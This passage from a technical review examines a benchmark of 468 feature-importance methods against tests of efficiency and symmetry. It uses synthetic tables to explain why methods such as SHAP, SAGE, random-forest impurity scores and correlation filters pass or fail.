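- Test 1 (efficiency): add up the scores and compare the sum with $\mathrm{Dep}(Y\mid N)$, the dependency of the target on all features. Repeat for all 28 tables.
- Test 2 (efficiency): run the method on a second table that contains no more information about the target than the first, and compare the two sums. Repeat for 11 pairs of tables.
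- Test 3 (symmetry): in each of the 15 tables with interchangeable features, check that those features have equal scores.
- Test 4 (range): check on all 28 tables that no score is below 0.
- Test 5 (range): check on all 28 tables that no score is above 1.
- Test 6 (bounds): compute $\mathrm{Dep}(Y\mid X_i)$ for each feature, divide by the number of features, and check that the feature's score is at least that large.
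- Test 7 (bounds): check that no score exceeds $\mathrm{Dep}(Y\mid N)$.

The filter that scores each feature by its own dependency fails Tests 1 and 2. Adding the clone to the three bits raises the sum of the filter's scores from 1.71 to 2.29, although the clone contains no new information. The filter passes the other five tests and would pass them on any table, because interchangeable features have equal dependencies and Dep never falls when features are added.

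Test 1 depends on the scale of the scores, and Test 2 does so much less. If BP-FI reported percentages, its scores would add up to 100 before and after the clone is added, so it would pass Test 2 but fail Test 1. Most pairs in Test 2 differ by one or more added columns, but in two pairs from the dependent family, the second table replaces an unrelated feature with $Y^2$ or $Y^3$. The correct total is 1 for both kinds of pair.

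The choice of tables also makes some of these tests nearly the same. In 25 of the 28 tables, the features determine the target completely, so $\mathrm{Dep}(Y\mid N)$ is 1. It is 0 in the other three, the two null-independent tables and the XOR table with one flip missing. Test 1 therefore only checks whether the scores total 1 or 0. Test 7 repeats Test 5 on the 25 tables and adds something only on the remaining three, where any positive score fails.

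Test 3 uses Dep to determine which features are interchangeable. Dep treats the target's values as labels, so the three bits of the binary table are interchangeable. But for a method that treats the target as a number, $X_3$ changes it by 4 and $X_1$ by only 1.

A method can also pass some tests without measuring importance. A function that returns 0 for every feature of every table would pass Tests 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7. It would fail Test 1, and would also fail Test 6 wherever a feature is informative by itself.

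### The other eleven tests

The remaining tests check further properties that Pries and colleagues proved for BP-FI, or compare the scores with specific values.

| Test | Requirement | Checked on |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | A null-independent feature scores 0 | 8 tables |
| 9 | A feature that scores 0 is null-independent | 28 tables |
| 10 | One fully informative and two null-independent features score 1, 0 and 0 | 1 table |
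| 11 | No feature scores higher than a fully informative one | 11 tables |
| 12 | A feature with fewer bins never scores higher than one with more | 3 tables |
| 13 | Adding a feature can raise another feature's score | 9 pairs |
| 14 | Adding a feature can lower another feature's score | 9 pairs |
| 15 | Adding a clone does not raise the original's score | 3 pairs |
| 16 | The order of the columns does not affect the scores | 6 pairs |
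| 17 | The two XOR features score ½ each, and an unrelated third scores 0 | 2 tables |
| 18 | The features of the probability tables score $p$ and $1-p$ | 11 tables |

Tests 13 and 14 reverse the usual logic because they check whether something can happen. A single example proves the property, and a method fails if none is found. Pries and colleagues note that a method that fails may still be able to raise or lower a score on another table.

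Tests 12 and 16 do not quite match the theorems behind them. Test 12 relies on the theorem that replacing a feature with a function of itself never raises its BP-FI score. The 1,000-bin feature equals the target, so every coarser feature is a function of it. But the 10-bin feature is not a function of the 50-bin feature, because their grids do not line up. Target values near 0.105 and 0.115 both round down to 5/49 on the 50-bin grid, but to 0 and 1/9 on the 10-bin grid. The theorem therefore does not determine which of these two features should score higher. BP-FI scores the 50-bin feature higher, at 0.342 against 0.297 in the smallest of the three tables.

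The mismatch in Test 16 matters more. One of its six pairs is a binary table with its columns in two different orders, as the test requires. The other five compare the probability table for $p$ with the one for $1-p$. These two tables contain the same information but encode it with different values, although Pries and colleagues describe them as the same data up to the order of features and rows. In the table for $p$, the first feature decides the target in the rows with even values. In the table for $1-p$ with its columns swapped, the first feature decides the target in the rows with odd values.

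Some methods' scores depend on those numbers. The collection includes a chi-squared filter that adds up a feature's values within each class of the target and compares the sums with what an unrelated feature would produce. It gives $X_1$ a score of about 5.3 when $p=0.1$, and $X_2$, which plays the same part when $p=0.9$, a score of about 9.1. Column order does not affect this filter, yet it fails Test 16. A failure on these five pairs therefore shows that a method is sensitive to order or to coding, but not which. The same difference may explain why methods miss the right scores less often for $p$ below one half than for the matching $1-p$, a result that Pries and colleagues found unexpected.

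### Tolerance, undefined scores and time limits

Computers round numbers, so every test allows a margin of 0.01. A score of −0.01 still counts as 0, but a score of 0.05 does not. The margin usually makes a test easier to pass, but it can make Test 9 harder, because a method fails that test if it gives a score within 0.01 of zero to a feature that contributes anything. Pries and colleagues defend this by saying that their features are either null-independent or far from it, and the smallest nonzero BP-FI score on any of the tables is 0.1.

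That defence works for methods on the same scale as BP-FI, but the margin is a fixed amount rather than a percentage of the scores. A method with scores in the tens passes the symmetry test only if its scores for two features match to within a tenth of a percent or better. If a method's scores all lie between 0 and 0.01, it passes even when one score is many times the other.

Some methods return an infinite value or an undefined one, which software writes as NaN ("not a number"). For example, computing a correlation coefficient involves dividing by the feature's spread, which means dividing zero by zero for a column that never changes. Either value fails Test 1, and an undefined value also fails both range tests. In Tests 2 and 3, however, two undefined values count as equal, as do two infinite ones, so a method can pass the symmetry test without successfully scoring either feature.

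Each method had one hour per table on a desktop processor (an Intel i7-12700K) that ran four methods at a time. If a method took longer or crashed, and the test could not go ahead, Pries and colleagues recorded "no result" instead of a failure. They accept that this could exclude an accurate but slow method, and argue that an hour is reasonable for tables this small. Small tables also suit BP-FI, which has to compute Dep for every subset of the features. The number of subsets grows from 64 with six features to more than a billion with 30.

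Most of the missing results come from the three tables with increasing bins. At least 63 methods ran out of time on each of them. These tables have 1,000 rows and 1,000 different target values, so a classifier has to learn 1,000 classes from one example each. If a method holds back some rows to measure accuracy, the classes of those rows are missing from the training data.

Finally, each method ran only once on each table, although many of the methods involve chance. A random forest trains each tree on a random selection of rows, which reintroduces the sampling noise that the fixed draw had removed. Pries and colleagues show this with two runs of one forest on the binary table with a clone and the extra column $Y^2$.

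| Feature | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Clone of $X_1$ | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| $X_1$ | 11.7 | 12.0 |
| $X_2$ | 17.9 | 17.4 |
| $X_3$ | 15.2 | 15.6 |
| $Y^2$ | 37.7 | 37.1 |

The clone scores higher than the original in the first run and lower in the second. Both runs fail the symmetry test, but the gap between the two copies looks like noise and might vanish in an average over many runs. The gap between $X_2$ and $X_3$ has the same sign both times, which suggests a systematic difference, though two runs are too few to tell. Pries and colleagues agree that repeated runs would have given a better picture, but say that the number of methods and tables made them infeasible. They also consider randomness a defect in itself, because they think a dataset should have only one correct set of scores.

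## Efficiency: do the scores add up to the right total?

BP-FI is the only one of the 468 methods that passes Test 1, which checks whether the sum of a method's scores equals the dependency of the target on all features. Pries and colleagues record 466 failures and one method that gave no result on any table. Test 2 is more lenient because it only requires the sum to stay the same between two tables that contain the same information about the target. 92 methods pass, 369 fail and 7 have no result. The sum rises on at least one pair of tables for 279 of the failing methods and falls on at least one pair for 232, so it does both for at least 142 methods.

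### Where the total moves

| First table | Second table | Methods whose total changes |
|---|---|---|
| Three bits | A clone of one bit added | 188 |
| Three bits | A clone and $Y^2$ added | 302 |
| Three bits | A clone, $Y^2$ and $Y^3$ added | 311 |
| Three bits | The same three columns added, different order | 299 |
| Three unrelated features | A constant column added | 163 |
| Three binned features | Two more binned features added | 190 |
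| Three binned features | A clone of the finest one added | 95 |
| One informative, two unrelated features | $Y^2$ in place of one unrelated feature | 203 |
| One informative, two unrelated features | $Y^2$ and $Y^3$ in place of both | 194 |
| XOR of two coin flips | A clone of one flip added | 124 |
| XOR of two coin flips | An unrelated feature added | 117 |

Methods do worst on the binary table, especially when the new columns include one that determines the target by itself. The figure of 95 is low partly because many methods ran out of time on the binned tables. The counts of 311 and 299 come from tables with the same columns in a different order, so the results for at least a dozen methods changed because of column order or chance.

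The filter that scores each column by its own dependency gives a total that is too high. A removal rule scores each column by what is lost without it, as LOCO does, and its total is too low if that loss is measured by Dep.

| Table | Correct total | Sum of own dependencies | Sum of losses on removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three bits | 1 | 1.71 | 0.43 |
| Clone added | 1 | 2.29 | 0.29 |
| Clone and $Y^2$ added | 1 | 3.29 | 0 |

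A column's removal score measures only the information that the other columns lack. Once $Y^2$ is in the table, dropping any single column loses no information about the target, so every column scores 0 although together they determine the target. Covert, Lundberg and Lee's *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* treats removal scores and single-column scores as approximations of how well each set of features predicts the target. Removal scores approximate this well only for sets missing at most one feature, and single-column scores only for sets containing at most one.

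Some failures on Test 2 come from variation between runs rather than miscounted information. Pries and colleagues ran a random forest twice on the same table, the one with a clone and $Y^2$, and its scores added up to 94.6 the first time and 93.5 the second. That difference is more than a hundred times the tolerance. A method that varies this much would almost certainly fail Test 2 even if new columns had no systematic effect on its total.

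Five other methods fail only because one of the two sums is undefined. One is the F-test filter in scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. It divides a feature's variation between classes by its variation within them, so its score for a constant column is undefined. On the binary tables, its sums are infinite both before and after the new columns are added, because no bit varies among rows with the same target value. This counts as stable. Three of the 92 passing methods pass only because the same rule applies to undefined sums.

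### The near misses on Test 1

Three versions of the random forest fail Test 1 only on the three tables where the total should be 0. Their impurity scores always add up to 1 because the software divides each score by the sum. The correct total is 1 on the other 25 tables, so the forests pass there whatever they have learned, as would random positive scores divided by their sum.

On the three remaining tables the features are useless, but by chance they look slightly informative in each tree's random sample of rows. The division then scales up the resulting tiny reductions in mixing until they add up to 1.

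AdaBoost has the opposite problem. Its total is 0 instead of 1 on the three XOR tables that contain both coin flips. AdaBoost trains a sequence of small trees, giving more weight to the rows that earlier trees got wrong, and by default each tree in scikit-learn's version contains a single question. In an exactly balanced XOR table, no question about one coin flip makes the target any less mixed, so every impurity reduction is 0. AdaBoost gets the total right on all the other tables, including the tables of useless features, where 0 is correct.

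Of the methods that nearly pass, lssvmRadial from the R package caret has the fewest failures, with two. It is a support-vector machine, which classifies rows by which side of a fitted boundary they fall on. It fails only on the two null-independent tables, where it gives every feature a score of 0.5. The scores therefore add up to 1.5 for three useless columns and 2 for four, which is more than its total for columns that determine the target perfectly. For an analyst looking for columns to drop, AdaBoost's mistake on XOR patterns would do less harm on most tables, because those patterns are rarer than useless columns.

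### Which total is the right one?

Pries and colleagues designed BP-FI to show how much each feature contributed to the total dependency, so it makes sense for its scores to add up to exactly that total. But Shapley methods with other worth functions distribute different totals.

SHAP is the clearest example of a method that satisfies efficiency. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) calls this property local accuracy, meaning that the scores for one row plus the model's average output equal the model's output for that row. If a model predicts 5,200 bicycle rentals for a Saturday and its average prediction is 4,500, the scores for that Saturday add up to 700. If an analyst instead compares the prediction with a reference day of 1,000 rentals, the scores add up to 4,200. Both totals satisfy efficiency, and neither is related to Dep. Sarpong and Commey want every study to report which reference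 it uses.

Covert and colleagues' own method, SAGE, produces global scores with a total based on prediction error. The worth of a feature set $S$ is

$$v_f(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\varnothing,Y)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_S(X_S),Y)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the loss, $f_S$ is the model's prediction averaged over the features outside $S$, and $f_\varnothing$ is the average prediction. SAGE scores are the Shapley values of this function, so they add up to the reduction in loss that the model achieves with all its features. If the loss is cross-entropy, which penalises a model for giving the correct label a low probability, and the model is as good as the data allow, the total equals the mutual information between the features and the target.

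For the three bits this is $\ln 8\approx2.08$, with or without a clone. An ideal SAGE would therefore fail Test 1 on both tables and pass Test 2 on the pair. Real versions fall short of the ideal because the model is imperfect and the usual algorithm ignores how missing features correlate with the others when it fills them in.

Papers also use several other totals. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) averages SHAP scores for the probability that a classifier gives to each row's correct label. The total is a gain in accuracy, which is how much more often a label drawn from the model's probabilities for a row is correct than one drawn from its probabilities for another random row. *qshap* (2026) divides up $R^2$, the share of the target's variance that a model explains, and *Regional Explanations* (2026) describes a global Shapley value with the same kind of total. In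 *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), the total is the variance of the model's output. This variance does not depend on whether the output is correct, so a model that has memorised noise can have a large total.

The next table gives these totals for a model that predicts as well as its features allow. The last column is for a single 0/1 feature that matches a balanced 0/1 target in three out of four data rows.

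| What the scores add up to | Three bits | XOR | One feature, right ¾ of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency (BP-FI) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Share of variance explained | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Mutual information (SAGE with cross-entropy) | 2.08 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| Gain in accuracy | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Variance of the model's output | 5.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |

Every row of this table satisfies efficiency for its own worth function, but only the first two would pass Test 1 on the three bits or the XOR. Those two differ on the imperfect feature, and the study includes no dataset with such a feature. The correct total in Test 1 is always 0 or 1, so the test gives no reason to prefer Dep to another measure that runs from 0 for no information to 1 for complete information.

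At least 162 of the 466 failures come from SHAP and SAGE methods, whose scores were not designed to add up to Dep.

A correct total also doesn't show that the individual scores are good. *Explaining the data or explaining a model?* (2020) compares several methods on the XOR table. Shapley values based on distance correlation, a measure of statistical dependence, give each coin flip 0.265, and those based on HSIC, another such measure, give each 0.16. These scores add up to 0.53 and 0.32, so both methods would fail Test 1. The built-in scores of XGBoost, a popular tree ensemble, add up to the required 1, but they give one flip 1 and the other 0.

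Test 2 is closer to the idea behind the axiom because it works for any total that depends only on the information in the table, but it suits scores about data better than scores about models. Adding a useless column means retraining the model, and the new model may predict worse. If the SAGE total falls for this reason, it fails the test even though it describes the new model correctly.

There is also a case against requiring a total at all. *Feature Importance* objects that nobody has explained why importance should be additive, particularly when features interact. In the XOR table, the removal rule gives both columns a score of 1. The sum measures nothing, but each score correctly measures how much worse off an analyst would be without that column. BP-FI's score of ½ for a flip is neither the flip's worth alone nor the worth lost by removing it. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing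 Variable Importance Measures* (2025) reports a related criticism, that the size of a Shapley value corresponds to nothing tangible, such as a percentage of explained variance. This is fair for a single score, but when the worth is $R^2$, efficiency guarantees that the scores add up to exactly the percentage of explained variance.

Whether the scores must add up to a known total depends on how they will be used. A total is necessary for saying that temperature accounts for a third of the table's information about rentals. But someone deciding whether to keep paying for a weather feed only needs to know the loss from removing it.

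### Averaging absolute SHAP values

SHAP scores add up to the right total for each individual prediction. Averaging their absolute values across predictions, which *Summarize with Caution* (2022) calls the status quo for global scores, does not preserve this property.

Consider again the model that predicts $X_1-X_2$ when $X_2$ is a copy of $X_1$. Suppose the table has two rows, one where both features are 1 and one where both are −1. The model's output is 0 for both rows. A common version of SHAP, which fills in absent features from randomly chosen rows, gives these scores:

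| | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prediction | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Second prediction | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of absolute values | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Each prediction equals the average prediction, so the local scores correctly add up to 0. The global scores, which average the absolute values of the local scores, add up to 2, which matches no property of the model's output. If the model is instead $X_1+X_2$, its outputs are 2 and −2 and its local scores are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), but the global scores are again 1 and 1. The global scores alone therefore can't distinguish a model with constant output from one whose output varies between −2 and 2.

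Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) write in *The Attribution Impossibility* that taking absolute values and averaging both break SHAP's sum rule. Averaging alone preserves the rule, because the sum of the averages is the average of the sums. But over a whole dataset, the differences between the predictions and their average add up to 0, so with a plain average the total to divide among the features is 0.

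Frye, Rowat and Feige avoid this without absolute values by averaging the scores for each row's correct label, but some features can then have negative global scores. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) found an example in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, for a network that predicts the age of abalone. The score was negative because SHAP had tested the network on unrealistic combinations of measurements, and the negative score disappeared when they restricted the calculation to realistic ones.

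Mean absolute SHAP also does not use the recorded targets, so Covert and colleagues class it with the methods whose scores are unrelated to gains in predictive performance. It can still show which features affect a model's output, but its sum does not measure how well the features predict.

### What dividing by the sum repairs

Dividing any set of positive scores by its sum makes the scores total 1. The rescaled method passes Test 1 on the 25 tables where the correct total is 1, and passes Test 2 on every pair. Multiplying the rescaled scores by $\mathrm{Dep}(Y\mid N)$ would also correct the totals on the other three tables. Efficiency is thus easy to satisfy on its own, since it imposes only one equation however many features there are.

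The division fails if every score is 0, as with AdaBoost on the XOR tables, and it can produce very large scores if positive and negative ones nearly cancel. It also hides how weakly the features may predict the target. The feature that is right three times out of four would score 1, the same as a perfect one. For mean absolute SHAP, $X_1-X_2$ and $X_1+X_2$ would both have scores of ½ and ½, which add up to 1 but still don't distinguish between the two.

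It also doesn't stop a method from counting the same information twice. After division, the filter that scores columns by their own dependency gives each of the three bits 1/3. With one clone of the first bit, all four columns score 1/4, so the two copies together get half of the total importance. Five copies get 5/7, and their combined share approaches 1 as more are added. Under BP-FI the copies' combined share also grows, but it never exceeds 4/7, the dependency of the target on that bit alone.

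A fixed total also makes the gap between two scores noisier, as Caraker and colleagues work out for SHAP. If two scores must add up to a constant $C$, then $\phi_2=C-\phi_1$, and any error that raises one lowers the other by the same amount. The gap between them is $2\phi_1-C$, with variance $4\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of each score. For two independent scores it would be $2\sigma^2$. With $m$ features, the variance of a gap is $m/(m-1)$ times what it would be for independent scores, so the effect is strongest for pairs. In SHAP this holds only within a single model and row, because retraining the model changes $C$. Dividing by the sum sets $C$ to 1 for every model, so in a table with two features, one score also rises as the other falls across retrained models. The division doesn't change the order of the features, so a method that ranked a useless column first will still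 do so.

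## Symmetry: do interchangeable features get equal scores?

Dividing scores by their sum corrects the total but doesn't make unequal scores equal. Test 3 checks whether interchangeable features get equal scores. Of the 468 methods, 45 pass, 421 fail and 2 have no result. Test 16 checks whether scores stay the same when the columns are reordered. Pries and colleagues record 172 passes, 288 failures and 8 methods without a result.

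A method fails Test 3 if its scores for any interchangeable pair differ by more than 0.01 on any of 15 tables. The pairs include clones, the bits of the binary table, the two XOR coin flips, and equally useless columns. The paper reports only the totals, but these imply that at least 125 of the 172 methods that pass Test 16 fail Test 3, since at most 45 can also pass Test 3 and at most 2 can lack a result there. Randomness or sensitivity to column order would usually show up in Test 16 as well, so most of these 125 probably fail for some other reason.

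### Labels treated as numbers

Scoring each feature by its Pearson correlation with the target is one such case. In the table of three bits, $Y=X_1+2X_2+4X_3$, and the correlation of a bit with $Y$ is its weight divided by $\sqrt{21}$, so the scores are 0.218, 0.436 and 0.873. They are far from equal, even though they do not depend on column order or chance.

A Shapley value can fail in the same way. If the worth of a feature set is the $R^2$ of a linear model, the three bits score 1/21, 4/21 and 16/21. These scores add up to 1, and they satisfy Shapley's symmetry axiom because $X_3$ adds more $R^2$ than $X_1$. They still fail Test 3 because the bits are interchangeable under Dep.

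This judgment is fair when the target is a label, because renumbering the eight classes would change the correlations without changing the information in the table. If the target were a quantity, such as a number of bicycles, the bit that adds four bicycles should get a higher score than the bit that adds one.

### How one tree divides the credit

Tree methods have a different problem because the credit for a split depends on when the split occurs. Suppose a decision tree splits the rows of the binary table by $X_1$, then $X_2$, then $X_3$. Gini impurity is a common measure of how mixed the targets in a group are. It is the probability that two rows drawn at random from the group have different targets. Entropy is another common measure.

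| Rows separated by | Gini impurity left | Share of Gini reduction | Entropy left, in bits | Share of entropy reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7/8 | | 3 | |
| $X_1$ | 3/4 | 1/7 | 2 | 1/3 |
| $X_1$, $X_2$ | 1/2 | 2/7 | 1 | 1/3 |
| $X_1$, $X_2$, $X_3$ | 0 | 4/7 | 0 | 1/3 |

With Gini impurity, the last bit gets four times the credit of the first, although splitting on the bits in any other order would give the same predictions. Entropy gives the bits equal shares here, but not when the target is the XOR of two coin flips. In that case, the first split leaves the target as mixed as before and the second removes all the mixing, so under either measure the flip used first scores 0 and the other gets all the credit.

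Fryer, Strumke and Nguyen (2021) found this in *Model independent feature attributions*, which compares seven methods on 10,000 rows of XOR data. The article appeared in PeerJ Computer Science and is the journal version of *Explaining the data or explaining a model?*.

| Method | First flip | Second flip |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 3.19 | 3.19 |
| Shapley value of distance correlation | 0.265 | 0.265 |
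| The same, with a version unaffected by rescaling | 0.265 | 0.265 |
| Shapley value of HSIC | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| XGBoost trained on one feature at a time | 0 | 0 |
| Dependence of the target on each feature alone | 0 | 0 |
| XGBoost's built-in importance | 1 | 0 |

Six of the seven methods are symmetric. Two of them give both flips 0 because they never consider the features together, so they miss the pattern. Scores vary widely among the other four, with SHAP giving each flip 3.19 and another method giving each 0.265. SHAP's scores are probably in log-odds, the scale on which XGBoost adds up its trees. Two scores of 3.19 would together correspond to a probability of about 99.8%.

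The asymmetric method's scores come from a model that easily reaches perfect accuracy on validation data. Fryer and colleagues note that the scores of 1 and 0 can also be reversed. The average over many such models could therefore be symmetric even though no single model's scores are.

### What happens to two copies of a column

Exact clones offer a tree the same splits, so after it splits on one copy, it gains nothing from the other. The XGBoost documentation explains why the resulting scores depend on the type of ensemble. In a random forest, the trees are independent, so about half use copy A and half use copy B, and the two share the credit. In boosting, each tree focuses on the errors of the earlier trees. Once one tree has used A, little remains for B to explain, so A should get all the credit. The documentation adds that this is not always so simple in practice.

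A commenter in *Collinearity and Gradient Boosted Machines*, a thread on an online course's forum, disagrees and expects scikit-learn's ordinary gradient boosting to give each copy half the importance, because it chooses between them at random.

A formula from Caraker and colleagues suggests when each answer is right. In boosting, the favoured one of two correlated features gets about

$$\frac{1}{1-\alpha\rho^2}$$

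times the credit of the other, where $\rho$ is their correlation and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the signal that each tree captures. For exact copies $\rho=1$. If every tree captures nearly all of the signal, the ratio is enormous, as XGBoost's documentation predicts. If each tree captures a tenth, the ratio is only 1.11, because later trees have plenty left to assign to the other copy.

The effect can matter even when the copies are inexact. With $\rho=0.9$ and $\alpha=1$, the ratio is 5.3. For lasso regression, Caraker and colleagues give an infinite ratio for any positive correlation. For random forests, the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows.

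### A forest that fails by 0.4

Pries and colleagues ran a random forest twice on the binary table with a clone and $Y^2$, and the results illustrate both randomness and the effect of the fixed tolerance. In the first run, the copies of $X_1$ scored 12.1 and 11.7, a gap forty times the tolerance, while $X_2$ and $X_3$ scored 17.9 and 15.2. Dividing each run's scores by their sum puts them on the scale of BP-FI.

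| Feature | First run | Second run | BP-FI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone of $X_1$ | 0.128 | 0.122 | 0.148 |
| $X_1$ | 0.124 | 0.128 | 0.148 |
| $X_2$ | 0.189 | 0.186 | 0.183 |
| $X_3$ | 0.161 | 0.167 | 0.183 |
| $Y^2$ | 0.399 | 0.397 | 0.338 |

The copies now agree to within 0.01 in both runs, so their failure came from the scale. $X_2$ and $X_3$ still differ by 0.029 in the first run and 0.019 in the second, so the forest would fail Test 3 on any scale.

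More trees would narrow the gap between the copies, but the number needed on the original scale is impractical. If each tree gave the copies' joint credit of 23.8 to one of them at random, the typical gap after $T$ trees would be $23.8/\sqrt{T}$, which falls to 0.01 at about 5.7 million trees. For the divided scores, about 630 trees would be enough.

The gap between $X_2$ and $X_3$ may not shrink at all. A likely reason is that trees split numerical columns at thresholds. $X_3$ is 1 when $Y$ is at least 4, so one threshold on $Y^2$ between 9 and 16 separates the rows exactly as $X_3$ does. Recovering $X_2$ from $Y^2$ takes three thresholds. For a tree, $Y^2$ is therefore a much better substitute for $X_3$ than for $X_2$, and it takes more credit from $X_3$. Dep doesn't depend on how many splits a model needs, so the two bits are interchangeable under Dep.

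### When the order of the columns matters

Lemaître (2018), in *How does the random state influence the decision tree splits?*, explains that scikit-learn's trees search the columns in shuffled order and, when two splits are equally good, keep the first one found. Moving a column can change the result of a single run, but no position has an advantage on average.

According to the reply in *Collinearity and Gradient Boosted Machines*, scikit-learn's histogram-based boosting, a faster variant, lacks this shuffle and always picks the first of two equivalent columns. In every run, the first of two identical columns therefore gets all of the pair's importance and the second gets none. Swapping the columns reverses their scores. Lemaître also mentions a proposal to make ordinary trees always choose the same feature in a tie. That would remove one source of variation between runs, but it would make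 the asymmetry permanent instead of random.

In the fixed draw, the three bits are exactly tied for the first split, so the software's tie-breaking rule decides which one is used. In a random sample, one bit would usually be slightly better than the others, so the rule would matter less.

Pries and colleagues find no argument for letting column order affect importance. They object to order-dependent methods by asking whether an analyst should average the scores over every possible order. But for a fast method, averaging over a few dozen random orders would be a practical fix.

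Column order does not explain all 288 failures on Test 16, because five of its six pairs, the probability tables for $p$ and $1-p$, also differ in coding. The number of methods that miss the correct scores differs between the two tables of a pair, as the next table shows.

| $p$ | Methods that miss at $p$ | Methods that miss at $1-p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 399 | 405 |
| 0.1 | 438 | 450 |
| 0.2 | 441 | 450 |
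| 0.3 | 445 | 453 |
| 0.4 | 442 | 451 |

The differences are small but all in the same direction. At $p=0.1$, most of the difference comes from the weaker feature. There, 412 methods miss its score, and 435 miss the score of its counterpart at $p=0.9$. This could be due to position, since the weaker feature comes first in one table and second in the other, or to the change of coding. Rerunning each table with only its two columns swapped would separate the two explanations.

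### Symmetry in the data and symmetry in the model

SHAP methods use Shapley's formula, but they can fail Test 3 even without programming errors or approximation. Shapley's axiom guarantees equal scores only for features that add the same worth to every set, and SHAP calculates that worth from a trained model. Two columns with the same information can affect that model's output differently.

Suppose a table contains a fair coin flip $X_1$ and its clone $C$, and the trained model outputs $X_1$. In a row where both are 1, the output is 1 and the average output is ½, so there is ½ to divide. If SHAP fills in absent features from randomly chosen rows, $X_1$ gets ½ and $C$ gets 0, because changing $C$ never changes the output. If SHAP uses the expected output given the known features, each gets ¼, because knowing either one determines the output. Both versions satisfy the symmetry axiom for their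 own worth functions. The first describes the model correctly and would fail Test 3. The second gives the clones equal scores, but it credits a column the model doesn't use.

For a method that describes a model, a more suitable axiom concerns features that the model treats alike. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) distinguishes two versions, using the model $f(x,y)=x+y$, whose output stays the same when $x$ and $y$ are swapped. Weak symmetry requires the two features to have equal scores only at inputs where $x=y$, while strong symmetry requires this at every input.

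Strong symmetry is too strict. When the input changes from the reference row $(0,0)$ to $(5,1)$, the output rises by 6. Efficiency and strong symmetry together would give each feature a score of 3, even though $x$ accounts for 5 of the 6.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that no method can satisfy strong symmetry together with three other axioms: efficiency, a score of 0 for any feature the model doesn't use, and linearity, which makes the scores for a sum of models the sums of their scores. Their example is a model that adds 1 if $x\ge0$ and another 1 if $y\ge0$. Both features are negative in the reference row, and the input has $x$ positive and $y$ negative. The first part of the model doesn't use $y$ and rises from 0 to 1, so $x$ must score 1 and $y$ must score 0. The second part doesn't use $x$ and stays at 0, so both features score 0. By linearity, the whole model's scores are 1 for $x$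 and 0 for $y$, but strong symmetry and efficiency require ½ for each.

Weak symmetry is easier to satisfy, but it also needs a condition on the reference row. For $x+y$ with the input $(2,2)$ and the reference row $(0,1)$, the natural scores are 2 and 1. Sundararajan and Najmi therefore require equal scores only if the two features have equal values in both the input and the reference row. Their reference-row version of the Shapley value always satisfies this axiom.

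The expected-output version does not, even when the features are independent. In Sundararajan and Najmi's example, $x$ is 2 with probability $p$ and otherwise 1, $y$ is 2 with probability $q$ and otherwise 1, and the model is again $x+y$. The average of $x$ is $1+p$, so for the input $(2,2)$ it gets

$$2-(1+p)=1-p,$$

and by the same steps $y$ gets $1-q$. If $p=0.5$ and $q=0.9$, the scores are 0.5 and 0.1, although the model treats the features identically and both have the value 2. The rarer value gets more credit because it raises the output further above the average. That is a sensible answer to the question of what makes this row unusual, but a reader could wrongly conclude that the model gives $x$ more weight.

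The same method can also give equal scores to features that deserve different ones, and these scores would pass any symmetry test. If every feature value in a row occurs nowhere else in the table, knowing any one of them identifies the row and hence the model's output. The first feature in any order therefore gets all the credit, so every feature has the same average score, however the model uses it. Sundararajan and Najmi report that adding a tiny amount of noise to their diabetes data would make all ten scores identical for this reason.

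Global scores made by averaging local ones can also differ between features that are interchangeable in the model. If $x$ is 3 or −3 and $y$ is 1 or −1, with equal probability, the average absolute SHAP scores for the model $x+y$ are 3 for $x$ and 1 for $y$, because $x$ varies more.

### Equal predictions, unequal scores

Path-dependent TreeSHAP, a widely used algorithm that computes SHAP scores from a tree's structure, can break symmetry even when both the data and the model's predictions are symmetric. Where the tree splits on an absent feature, the algorithm follows both branches and weights each by the share of training rows that took it.

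Suppose two 0/1 features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, are both 1 in 40% of rows and both 0 in another 40%. Only $X_1$ is 1 in 10% of rows, and only $X_2$ is 1 in the remaining 10%. The model outputs 1 only if both features are 1, and its tree splits on $X_1$ first. For a row where both features are 1, the worths are as follows.

- With no feature known, the worth is 0.4, the average output.
- With $X_1$ known, the row goes down the branch where $X_1=1$. In 80% of the training rows there, $X_2$ is also 1, so the worth is 0.8.
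- With $X_2$ known, half of the weight goes down each branch of the first split, and only one branch leads to an output of 1, so the worth is 0.5.
- With both known, the worth is 1.

Shapley's formula then gives

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(0.8-0.4)+\tfrac12(1-0.5)=0.45,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0.5-0.4)+\tfrac12(1-0.8)=0.15.$$

A tree that splits on $X_2$ first makes the same predictions but reverses the scores. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) constructs two trees that compute the same function, yet this algorithm ranks their features differently throughout one region of inputs. In *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024), the same feature gets a positive score in one tree and a negative score in another tree that makes identical predictions.

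### Averaging over models

Even a method that describes each model faithfully will change its ranking if retraining changes which features the model relies on more. Caraker and colleagues prove that when two features are so similar that one good model relies more on the first and another relies more on the second, no ranking of the pair can both reflect each model and stay the same after retraining. A ranking that reflects each model has to reverse between the two models. A method can meet both requirements only by leaving the pair unranked.

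Such instability appeared in 68% of 77 public datasets. For a perfectly symmetric pair of features, retraining reverses their order of importance half the time. In lending data, for example, income and debt-to-income ratio are often strongly correlated, so the random seed could determine which one a lender names as the main reason for refusing a loan.

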